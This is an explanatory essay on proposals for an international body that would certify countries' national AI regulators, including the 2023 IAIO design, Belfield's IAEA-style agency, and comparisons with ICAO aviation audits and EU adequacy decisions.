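# Certifying national AI regulators: designs for an international body that judges states' oversight of AI

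## What it means to certify a country's AI regulator

Some proposals for an international body on AI safety would have it inspect AI companies directly, while others would have it examine the national authorities that oversee them. Under jurisdictional certification, a design that a group of researchers worked out in 2023, the body would check whether each country's authorities have the laws, staff and will to control the AI companies in their territory, and would certify the countries that pass. Member countries would then restrict trade in AI products, and in inputs such as specialised chips, with uncertified countries.

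*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) arranges ways of monitoring states by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for governments to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A more intrusive approach is to check whether governments have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and, for money laundering, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already do this. The most intrusive is international inspection of the facilities themselves, which for AI would mean large data centres. Ho and colleagues add that it may be harder to get governments to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

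The usual model for direct inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments set it up in 1957 within the United Nations family, and the IAEA's *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency* gives its purpose as the safe, secure and peaceful use of nuclear technology. Much of its work is safeguards, which means accounting for, inspecting and monitoring nuclear material to verify that nobody diverts it to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. It then drew conclusions state by state. For 75 states it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and for 92 others it reached that conclusion only for the material they had declared. Sometimes it can reach no conclusion, as in 2025 with material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, according to the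 EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* of June 2026.

Direct inspection poses a particular problem for AI because technical secrets would probably reach rivals through the international inspectorate. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) expect that safety checks on the most advanced models will require close access to how companies build them. If a country's own authority does the checking, it can act as a "firewall" between the company and the international staff. But the international body then depends on what the authority knows, and is likely to miss any laboratory that the authority has overlooked.

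### The chain of oversight

Suppose that a company called Corvane trains a large AI model in an imaginary country, Estmark, where training a model of that size requires a licence. Estmark's domestic regulator, the AI Authority, issues the licences, inspects the companies and can fine them or stop a project. Every few years, auditors from an international body visit Estmark. They read the statute, interview the licensing staff and open a sample of files, but do not ask to see Corvane's model. They learn from the files that the Authority has approved every application on the strength of the applicant's own summary and has never tested anything, and they conclude that Estmark falls short of the standard. They can reach this conclusion even if Corvane's model is safe and Corvane has broken no rule, because they are judging Estmark's oversight.

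A country can also deserve its certificate when one of its companies misbehaves. If Corvane hid a dangerous test result, and the Authority found out, halted the project and fined the company, the auditors would have good reason to leave Estmark's certificate in place, because the Authority had done its job.

Only the Authority can punish Corvane, because the international body has no power over the company. The body also has little power over Estmark beyond its finding (its formal conclusion on whether the state has met the standard) and the certificate that depends on that finding. The pressure comes from other states when they restrict trade, and it affects every AI company in Estmark, including the careful ones.

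### The definition, and five things that resemble it

Jurisdictional certification is a formal judgement by an international body, the certifier, that a state's rules and its enforcement of them meet an agreed standard. The certifier decertifies a state by withdrawing its certificate. Enforcement matters as much as law in this definition. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the 2023 design, Trager, Kreps and Harack give both lax rules and a failure to enforce them as reasons why a jurisdiction might lack a certificate.

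**Firm-level inspection** is the direct examination of a company, a model or a data centre. An inspector who passes a model vouches for that model, whereas a body that certifies Estmark vouches only for the likelihood that Estmark's regulator will catch bad products. The 2023 design makes this distinction less clear in one case, because a small state could ask the international body to monitor its companies on its behalf, though the state itself would still have to impose any penalties.

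**Accreditation of private auditors** is easy to confuse with certification of regulators because both have three levels. In forestry, more than forty organisations audit companies against Forest Stewardship Council standards, and Assurance Services International alone accredits those organisations. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes the same arrangement in Japan, where certification bodies audit conformity to the standards of the International Organization for Standardization and a national accreditation body examines the certification bodies. Two international networks, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), provide for mutual recognition across borders, though *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that they must still be extended to AI. Accreditors examine the competence of auditors,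 so a country could have excellent accredited auditors and no AI law. Private auditors can refuse a company a certificate, but they cannot fine it or shut it down.

**Mutual recognition** is an agreement between two authorities to accept each other's systems or decisions. In 2019, the EU and Japan recognised each other's data protection systems as equivalent so that personal data could flow freely between them, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission finds that EU personal data flows can continue*. No third party assesses the two systems, and the result binds only the pair. Twenty countries would also need 190 agreements to recognise one another in pairs, whereas a certifier would need to assess only twenty countries.

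**Advisory peer review** may be the closest in method to certification. The IAEA runs an Integrated Regulatory Review Service that reviews national nuclear safety regulators. A government requests a review, usually two or three years ahead, and its regulator spends months assessing itself. Then 12 to 21 international experts visit for 9 to 15 days. They read documents, interview officials and watch the regulator at work, including on visits to the facilities it oversees. The IAEA completed 149 of these missions between 2006 and 2024. An AI certifier could borrow most of the procedure. But the experts issue recommendations and suggestions, with no pass or fail, and a regulator that does badly loses at most some standing among its peers. The IAEA encourages governments to publish the report but doesn't require it. An IAEA information sheet describes the service as "neither an inspection nor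 an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another.

**Unilateral equivalence** is the closest in effect. Under its data-protection law, the EU judges whether another country protects personal data adequately. The European Commission proposes a decision, a board of data-protection authorities gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it. Personal data can then flow to that country without further safeguards, as the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page explains. The Commission must look beyond data-protection rules to the country's rule of law, human rights and national security legislation, according to the legal text reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 45 GDPR Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision*. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that the country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but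 need not be identical, a test that EU Monitor sets out. The Commission must review each decision periodically, and it published its first review of South Korea in July 2026.

An adequacy decision is a judgement on a whole country's law and practice that brings an economic reward. It differs from jurisdictional certification in who judges and by what standard. The EU applies its own law through its own institutions, and Brazil, which received a decision in January 2026, had no vote on that law or in those institutions. A certifier's member states would agree on a standard, and the certifier would apply it to all of them, including the powerful ones. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, also treats regulation by one power with effects abroad as a separate route from building new international institutions.

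### Frontier AI and civilian AI

The 2023 design concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, able to pose serious risks to public safety. Developers train general-purpose models on broad data so that they are useful for many tasks, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. The word "frontier" is a little misleading, because a model's danger depends on what it can do and remains when a better model appears. Ho and colleagues observe that models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next. A regulator that watched only the newest models would soon be ignoring some that had once seemed dangerous enough to regulate.

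Civilian AI is all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out for practical reasons. Arms control is slow and often fails, whereas governments were already discussing domestic rules for commercial AI. Private companies also did most of the leading work. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and US firms about $47 billion. They also want limits on military AI, but they do not want civilian regulation to wait for those limits.

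The boundary between civilian and military AI is less clear than the definition suggests. A commercial model that an army buys is civilian if the test is who built it. But Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on the context in which people use the technology, which would make the same model military. A certifier would have to decide how to classify such models, because a state could otherwise shield a company from scrutiny by becoming its customer.

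### Why one country's weak oversight affects others

A company can offer a model online to users all over the world, whatever the quality of oversight at home. A trained model is also a set of digital files, which the company may publish or a thief may copy. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, so many more people can use a copy than could have built the original. Criminals can send AI-written phishing messages to people in any country, and someone could release a biological or chemical agent far from where an AI system helped design it. A government can therefore regulate its own companies strictly while its population remains exposed to harm from other countries' models. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may be ineffective even within the nation that adopts it.

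The industry crosses borders as well, though here the evidence is more mixed. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant machine-learning systems from 2022, which credits the United States with 16, the United Kingdom with 8, China with 3 and seven other countries with one or two each. If so few countries build the leading systems, an agreement among a handful of regulators might be enough, without a global certifier. But the concentration may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost $1 million four years later, putting a capability that began in three countries within reach of dozens. The estimates date from 2023 or earlier and the exact rate may well have changed, but the argument requires only that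 costs keep falling quickly.

Competition makes matters worse, because a government that expects lax rules to help its companies has a reason to loosen them, and its rivals then have a reason to follow. Trager and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In 2023 it was more a prediction based on incentives than something observed, although Ho and colleagues noted that people were already citing national competitiveness as an argument against AI regulation. Companies also have a reason to want good oversight in other countries, since a serious AI accident could damage the reputation of firms that had no part in it. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the reputation of nuclear power far beyond the countries where they happened.

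Countries can be certified without having identical laws. Trager and colleagues want common minimum standards for shared dangers, above all threats to public safety, but would let each country decide matters on which societies differ, such as privacy. Common standards would not be enough by themselves. Even if every state created an AI regulator, they point out, it would remain unclear whether the rules matched and whether states were enforcing them, so the certifier has to check both.

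### Where the idea came from

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues suggested, in little more than a sentence, that states might restrict imports of AI from countries that an international governance organisation had not certified, much as states refuse flights from countries that fall short of aviation standards. Three of them, Robert Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie, then developed the idea into a full design with nine others, two of them at Microsoft. The design appeared by early September and called the certifier the International AI Organization (IAIO).

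As of December 2026, neither the IAIO nor any other certifier of AI regulators exists, though leaders are still calling for new arrangements. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Euronews reported another call in November in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Some researchers already grade countries independently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts them into tiers from S down to D, partly by searching public sources for whether a country has signed AI cooperation agreements and whether its accreditation body belongs to the IAF or ILAC arrangements. These grades are for research, and a country in tier D does not lose access to any market because of them.

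## The proposal for an International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum requirements for national AI regulators, certify the states that meet them, and help states that ask for support. Participating states would give the certificates force by passing laws that restrict trade with uncertified states. In aviation and shipping, single agencies do both the standard-setting and the certifying.

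The IAIO would have nothing to certify until national regulators exist. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states will create theirs first, license AI companies or do something similar, and make those companies liable for harm. These states' regulators would then help other countries build similar regulators, exchange technical experts with them and decide how much technical information to share.

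To earn a certificate, a state would have to show that it has the required laws, powers and institutions (technical compliance) and can enforce those laws reliably. The IAIO would probably also test whether the laws produce the intended results (effectiveness). Each state could choose how to meet the standards in law. But Trager and colleagues would certify only states in "full compliance", so the minimum standards would have to be low enough for a serious regulator to meet in full.

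Trager and colleagues also think the IAIO could work without a treaty granting it powers, because states would seek its certificate if their trading partners demanded one. In their short summary of the design, they say a few major players could found the organisation, agree on the first standards and wait for others to join. In the full report, they recommend a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, is an encouraging precedent because 52 governments negotiated it in about a month. But Trager and colleagues also believe the great powers' interests are further apart on AI than on aviation, so the comparison is optimistic.

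### Three kinds of licence

As an example of what the standards might require, Trager and colleagues sketch three licensing systems that each state would run at home.

A company would need a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing. Before training begins, it would tell the regulator how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware. The company or outside testers would then assess the risks. The regulator would need a technical way to confirm that the company used the hardware it named. After release, the regulator would still control access to the model, for example by requiring protection against theft of its files or users retraining it for forbidden purposes.

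A company that trains large models would itself also need a licence. To get one, it would have to show that its systems are secure, that it follows official guidance on sharing models and that it has complied with the rules in the past. Trager and colleagues give no figure for how large a model must be before this requirement applies.

Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need licences too. Their operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or projects. They would have to account for every such chip they bought, protect the models on their machines from attackers, and report customers who were training frontier models. These rules would make the other licences harder to evade, because an unlicensed company would still need a data centre to train its models.

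The illustrative threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, counting all the arithmetic that the chips do during training. If a good chip of 2023 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 of them would reach the threshold in 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A data centre just large enough to need a licence could therefore spend about a month training a model just large enough to need one too.

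The threshold for models was low even when the report appeared. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the threshold. Belfield reports that by September 2024 governments were settling on a threshold of about 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest training runs up to then. The 1,000 chips in the example would need almost eight years for a run of that size. Belfield also thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, using tens of millions of chips, was possible by 2030. If taken literally in December 2026, a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover many models far behind the leading ones, and 1,000 chips would be a small data centre.

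Trager and colleagues offered both numbers only as examples. They say in their notes that regulators would have to adjust the threshold for models as algorithms improved, and that it might be better to define data centres by total computing speed than by number of chips. Regulators would also have to watch for companies that split a training run between several data centres to keep each one below the limit.

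It is unclear whether the threshold for models should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems. But Trager and colleagues define frontier AI by its danger to public safety, and the threshold should fall under that definition because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. Developers can also build a much more capable system on top of an existing model, and a count of the operations in the original training run would not reflect the added capability.

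Licensing would work alongside liability. Trager and colleagues point out that people harmed by AI in the United States might struggle even to establish a right to sue. They want new laws that penalise companies for breaking the standards on responsible development and release.

### The optional parts

Small states may have no realistic way to build an agency that can examine advanced AI, so the IAIO could monitor companies for any state that asked. The state would save the cost of building the agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data, and might reach the international market sooner. But Trager and colleagues would not count the state as fully compliant unless the IAIO's monitoring was credibly linked to the state's own penalties. Outside inspectors can also be more convincing. Hans Blix, when he led the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of an elevator company, and observed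 that a notice that the owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible.

Trager and colleagues think states using this service might be cheaper to certify. This advantage is doubtful, because the IAIO would then be judging oversight it had partly carried out itself. If it found that such a state had failed, it could also be admitting that its own monitors had failed. The design puts certification and monitoring in separate organs, which would help, but both would answer to the same board.

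Another option is a registry of specialised AI chips, each with its own identification number. The IAIO would record where the chips were and who owned them, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. Computing power is the easiest input to control because only one owner can hold a given chip at a time, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. A registry could partly make up for the IAIO's dependence on what national regulators know. If it listed 5,000 chips in a country whose regulator had licensed no data centre, the auditors would know to ask about them. Belfield suggests that a basic registry could begin with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

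Individual states could also run their own checks on foreign regulators or companies, as the United States does in aviation. A government might prefer this if it knew of a danger it was unwilling to explain to the IAIO. It could also make such checks a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues allow for this but note that an IAIO certificate is worth less if its holder must also satisfy the United States or China.

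### Legal form and board

Trager and colleagues leave open what kind of organisation the IAIO should be. It could be a UN agency, as ICAO is, but the five permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than in nuclear power. All five have nuclear weapons and do not want other states to get them. With AI, some might value an audit mainly for what it told them about a rival's companies.

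The IAIO could instead be a private non-profit organisation, like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages the internet's domain names. ICANN has worked well in several respects, but critics, including governments that want more influence over it, say it lacks legitimate oversight. The IAIO could also be a public-private partnership like Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries and has governments, companies and charities on its board. A summary box in the 2023 report calls the IAIO an independent non-profit organisation, but the main text leaves the choice open.

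Trager and colleagues think that a private or mixed body could revise its standards faster than an intergovernmental one. But their examples of such bodies, ICANN and Gavi, don't judge whether governments enforce their own laws. ICANN coordinates internet names, and Gavi provides aid. The IAIO's closest models, ICAO, the IMO and FATF, do judge governments, but all three are intergovernmental. The report therefore offers no precedent for a private IAIO.

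Trager and colleagues suggest modelling the board on the IAEA's, which guarantees seats to the ten states that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO could likewise reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, and the list would change as other countries caught up. Those states might refuse to take part without extra influence. Trager and colleagues also mention permanent seats, votes weighted by the size of a country's economy, and decisions by consensus, which in practice favour powerful states.

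Technical experts, civil society groups and states without frontier companies would also have seats. Trager and colleagues cite the Forest Stewardship Council as an example of balance, because its environmental, social and economic chambers have equal voting power. Reserved seats would probably bring in the states whose absence would do the most damage, but they would also put those states on the board that supervises the auditors of their own regulators. The report has no rule for board members with a stake in a decision.

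### The firewall argument

The argument for using the national regulator as a firewall starts from the access that safety testing requires. A tester can run some tests from outside the company by asking the model questions and examining its answers. Trager and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to need other tests, which require access to the model's internal values or the environment in which the company trained it.

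People and computers with such access can leak information. An inspector might learn about an algorithm, a way of preparing data or the settings of a training run, during normal work or by accident. A spy could also copy the inspectors' records.

The argument then depends on leaks being more likely, or more harmful, through an international body than through a national one. This is plausible for the states with the most advanced companies. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and some governments might join partly to learn secrets, as scholars believe happened at the IAEA. But it isn't true of every state. Trager and colleagues themselves suggest that a country with poor cybersecurity might hand monitoring over to the IAIO because its own agency could not keep sensitive data safe.

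Finally, the IAIO must be able to judge a regulator without learning the secrets that the regulator protects. This is the weakest part of the argument. Auditors in Estmark could easily see that the AI Authority had run no tests on Corvane's model. If the Authority had run ten, they would have to decide whether those were the right tests, which might depend on how the model works. The more closely the IAIO examines effectiveness, the more it will want to know about what the firewall is meant to hide.

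If all this holds, leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators reduces the flow of secrets to rivals but does not stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that writing the standards could itself require frontier knowledge, though they think many useful standards would not. An outsider can write a test for whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, or coerces its users, without knowing how the company built it. Setting a computing threshold without that knowledge is harder. If a company discovered a method that made training ten times more efficient, a model trained with a tenth of the permitted computing would be as capable as one trained at the limit without the method. A standard-setter who had not heard of the method would leave the threshold too high.

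The standard-setter might not need to know the method itself. As Trager and colleagues note, someone who knows how much computing a company used and how well the model scored can estimate the gain in efficiency. But competitors would learn even from that estimate that a large gain was possible. If only one company has the method, its own regulator may be able to manage the risk alone until the idea begins to spread.

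Trager and colleagues look to the IAEA's handling of intelligence reports as a model for information that the IAIO does need. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from governments. Its staff signed nondisclosure agreements, only a few of them saw the material, and informants could brief the director general in private. The IAIO could take similar precautions. It could also adopt a standard on one state's recommendation without hearing the technical justification, though other states would then have less reason to follow the standard. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to ease the problem but not fully solve it, and think the leading states will sometimes withhold information even when sharing it would serve the public.

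### Estmark applies for a certificate

Trager and colleagues describe what the IAIO would look for in much more detail than how it would decide. The gaps are easier to see if we follow Estmark through the whole process.

When the IAIO's founding states announce that they will soon refuse products containing Corvane's model, Estmark's parliament passes a licensing law and its government applies for a certificate. Estmark was not a founder, and the standards and procedure were written before it applied. The founders presumably hold certificates themselves, but the report does not explain who examined them or whether they certified one another. It also sets no deadline for deciding on an application. If the audit takes two years, Estmark's companies could be shut out of major markets for that long, even if their regulator does everything right.

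The auditors compare Estmark's law with the standards and judge whether the AI Authority can enforce it. Estmark must give them access to information about its regulation. The report does not specify how long the auditors stay or whether they can choose which licensing files to open. It also provides no way to resolve a dispute over a file that the Authority withholds because it contains Corvane's secrets. The firewall gives the Authority a legitimate reason to withhold such a file, but an Authority with something to hide could also cite it.

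Suppose the auditors conclude that the law is sound but that the Authority is short of two testing specialists. The decision on whether this counts as full compliance could fall to the auditors, the head of the IAIO, the board or a meeting of all the members. Trager and colleagues don't specify who decides, and they propose no voting rule. They also offer no provisional certificate for a state that has almost passed, so Estmark could in theory lose its markets over two vacancies. Here the IAIO is lenient and issues the certificate.

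The certificate has no stated expiry date. Estmark must keep meeting the standards, and Trager and colleagues want those to change as quickly as the technology does. So Estmark could fall out of compliance simply because the IAIO tightened a requirement. The report includes no grace period for certified states.

Three years later, Corvane has hired most of the Authority's testers at double their old salaries, and the remaining staff approve applications based on the applicants' own summaries. The IAIO might discover this at its next audit, but the report doesn't say how often audits should happen. Another government might report the problem, but the IAIO wouldn't have to audit early in response. Once the IAIO knows, it can send experts to help, since assistance is part of its job. It is also unclear how long it should help before withdrawing the certificate.

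If the help fails, the IAIO has to consider decertification, and the report again doesn't specify who decides or what majority is required. More is at stake than at the first decision because Estmark's companies now have foreign customers to lose. Yet the report provides no notice period, no appeal and no set procedure for Estmark to regain its certificate. It also leaves the status of Corvane's existing model unclear. Trager and colleagues want importing states to require that any AI used in developing a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. Corvane trained its model while Estmark held a certificate and the Authority was still doing its work properly. Customs officers could reasonably disagree about whether to admit the model.

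Trager and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains on the details, and they wanted states to settle the main procedures after a summit. But some of the missing rules determine who controls the organisation. If a simple majority of the board can decertify a state, even the largest powers are at risk, but if the states with reserved seats have a veto, they are practically immune. A government would want to know which rule would apply before it joined.

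### Other designs for judging states

Ho and colleagues had already proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization in July 2023, with a less definite role than the IAIO's. It would set standards and help states adopt them, and it might monitor compliance. Standards and assistance would be enough if the only problem was that differing national rules hindered trade, but monitoring would be needed where states had a reason to undercut one another.

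Ho and colleagues worried that international standard-setting would be too slow for AI, and suggested that small groups of leading or like-minded states might have to address urgent risks first. They also considered offering access to AI technology to attract members, possibly through a separate international body set up to share it. They treated monitoring as a possibility, whereas the IAIO proposal makes it central and shifts its target to governments.

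Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would work more directly with companies. It would harmonise national rules and audit compliance with them. It could begin by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised. Later it might monitor data centres remotely, for instance by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to respond in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the chip's work. Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors might check only whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

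Belfield proposes a second agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement, to give states a reason to cooperate. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that did not meet the Agency's standards. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule: members may not export nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

The Agency would certify jurisdictions, as the IAIO would, and also inspect firms. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the Agency had certified its domestic regulation. Belfield describes the IAIO as monitoring jurisdictions and the Agency as monitoring projects, meaning companies and their large computing facilities, but recognises that the difference is one of degree.

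If Corvane ran a secret data centre that Estmark's AI Authority had overlooked, the Agency might find it directly, whereas the IAIO would probably find it only through a registry. But the Agency's approach would require Corvane to accept international monitoring, which the firewall is meant to spare it. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

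The two plans also rely on different pressure. The IAIO's members would refuse AI products from uncertified states and might refuse to sell them inputs, whereas Belfield's plan relies on chips alone. In 2024 a handful of allied countries controlled the supply of the most advanced chips, so only a small group would have to cooperate. Chips also become outdated quickly, which makes it hard for a state to defeat the agreement by stockpiling them.

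The proposal assumes that advanced AI will continue to need enormous amounts of computing in one place. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. An import ban would still apply to a model trained cheaply on ordinary hardware, provided customs officials could tell where it came from.

Belfield is not much more specific about procedure than the 2023 report is. If a state that had lost access to chips began to comply, the states in the chip agreement could reassess it. This suggests that those states would make the final decision, whatever the Agency's auditors had concluded.

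A later proposal, which Trager also co-wrote, has no central certifier. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of national regulators that assure one another that the systems they supervise are safe. The United Kingdom would rely on a foreign regulator's assurance where it was credible, but would keep the power to act directly in an emergency. Its law would apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in the country. Each government would decide for itself which foreign regulators to believe. This avoids having to decide who votes in the IAIO, although the United Kingdom could accept a weak regulator that France rejects. Caputo and colleagues also concede that no state could build the network alone.

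Trager and Harack have not published a revised version of the IAIO. Their research group's publications page, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance*, runs to July 2026 and lists no later edition of the 2023 report. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024), a set of slides from March 2024, presents the same design and names its two forms of enforcement "basic" and "strong". The strong form makes trade restrictions a condition of certification.

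Their newer work is mostly about verification, or how states can tell whether others are keeping an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political prospects can depend on verification. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If such tools work, the firewall will matter less, because an international body could check some facts about a company directly and learn little else. Secrecy would then give governments less reason to prefer the IAIO to an agency like Belfield's.

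## Aviation and shipping: audits of a state's capacity to oversee

ICAO audits states on aviation, and the IMO audits them on shipping. Both leave most inspection of airlines and ships to national authorities. Neither can penalise a state that does badly, so the consequences depend on other governments.

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents rose through the late 1980s and the 1990s. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The other six were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

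### How ICAO audits an aviation authority

ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements" and scores each one. The table gives the average score for each element across 159 states, in per cent.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
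| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An authority with defined duties and enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for those staff | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on airlines, pilots and others before they may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
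| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections once they are operating | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Getting problems fixed on time, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Each year ICAO decides which states to visit based on their past results, their volume of aviation and their progress on known problems. It publishes its plans twice a year, so authorities have time to prepare.

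The auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", each of which belongs to one critical element and one subject area, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation. The list in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. An authority must back its answers with evidence, and if the auditors cannot get enough to show that the state complies, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. An AI certifier with the same rule would count a withheld file against Estmark's AI Authority, even if the Authority was protecting Corvane's secrets.

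The state's score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Questions on aircraft design, for example, do not apply to a country that designs no aircraft. Suppose that 700 questions apply to Estmark's aviation authority and it answers 490 satisfactorily. It scores 70 per cent. If it later corrects 35 of the unsatisfactory answers, its score rises to 75 per cent.

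After the audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan that sets out what it will do about each finding and by when. The plan alone does not raise the state's score, because ICAO closes a finding only when the state has fixed every deficiency in it and ICAO has verified the evidence. ICAO's experts can check laws, regulations and written procedures remotely, but they have to return to the country to check what inspectors do in practice. They made 15 such visits between 2022 and 2024.

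Every question counts equally towards the overall score, so a missing training record can lower it as much as an airline that should never have been licensed. ICAO therefore calculates a second score from the questions that matter most for safety. It also issues a separate warning, the Significant Safety Concern, when a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. In practice, it reserves this warning for immediate dangers, such as an authority that lets airlines fly without meeting minimum requirements. If the state does not resolve the concern in time, ICAO publishes it. A state's overall score does not determine whether it has such a concern.

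ICAO can also organise help. Trager and colleagues recount that after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved its safety concern.

### What the scores show

The average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, and in July 2026 ICAO put the 2025 average at 69 per cent. ICAO sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. If the IAIO asked as many questions as ICAO does and required full compliance, it would certify hardly anyone. It would need a much shorter list of questions, or a way to separate serious failures from trivial ones.

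States have improved most in the elements that a central government can most easily put in place. The first five elements in the table rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points over the decade, while the last three, which ICAO groups as "implementation", rose by only 3.7. The gap is widest in western and central Africa, where the average state scored 83 per cent for its legislation in 2024 and 36 per cent for resolving safety issues. Building an authority that will ground a well-connected airline takes longer than copying another country's aviation law.

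Even the last three elements mostly measure whether the authority has documented procedures and uses them, rather than safety itself. A state could in principle score well on surveillance if its inspectors followed every procedure but missed dangerous faults.

Repeat audits show mixed results. Between 2014 and 2024, ICAO compared 89 audits with the previous audit of the same state. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO's statement that states tend to improve with every new audit overstates this record, since 44 per cent of the scores fell. The comparison is imperfect evidence either way, because ICAO chooses states partly by risk and sometimes revises its questions. But changes this large make an old score a poor guide to what an authority is like now.

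Many of ICAO's audit scores are old. ICAO carried out 36 full or near-full audits from 2022 to 2024, while it was still recovering from the pandemic. At 12 a year, it would need 16 years to visit all 193 members once. It doesn't try to visit them in strict rotation, and states report to it between visits, but 34 members had received no audit or validation since the programme changed its method about a decade earlier. States also postponed ten planned activities in those three years. An AI certifier working at this pace would be certifying regulators on evidence that predated several generations of models.

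More frequent audits would need more auditors or fewer questions. A group of experts who reviewed the programme wanted the questions to focus more closely on safety oversight, partly to reduce the administrative burden (ICAO, *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts*).

### Who imposes the penalty

ICAO cannot ground an airline. Individual governments can, and the larger ones reach their own judgement first.

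The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992. It covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or carry passengers on behalf of US airlines. It uses ICAO's standards but sends its own staff. Authorities that meet the standards are placed in Category 1, and those that don't are placed in Category 2. Like ICAO, the FAA rates the authority and not the airlines, so a careful airline shares its regulator's rating.

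Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. A Category 2 rating is usually milder. Airlines that already fly there can keep their existing services, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. US airlines must also stop selling tickets under their own flight codes for flights that the country's airlines operate. Allowing existing services but no new ones might suit AI as well. If Estmark lost its certificate, its customers could keep using Corvane's existing model, but importing states would refuse any new one.

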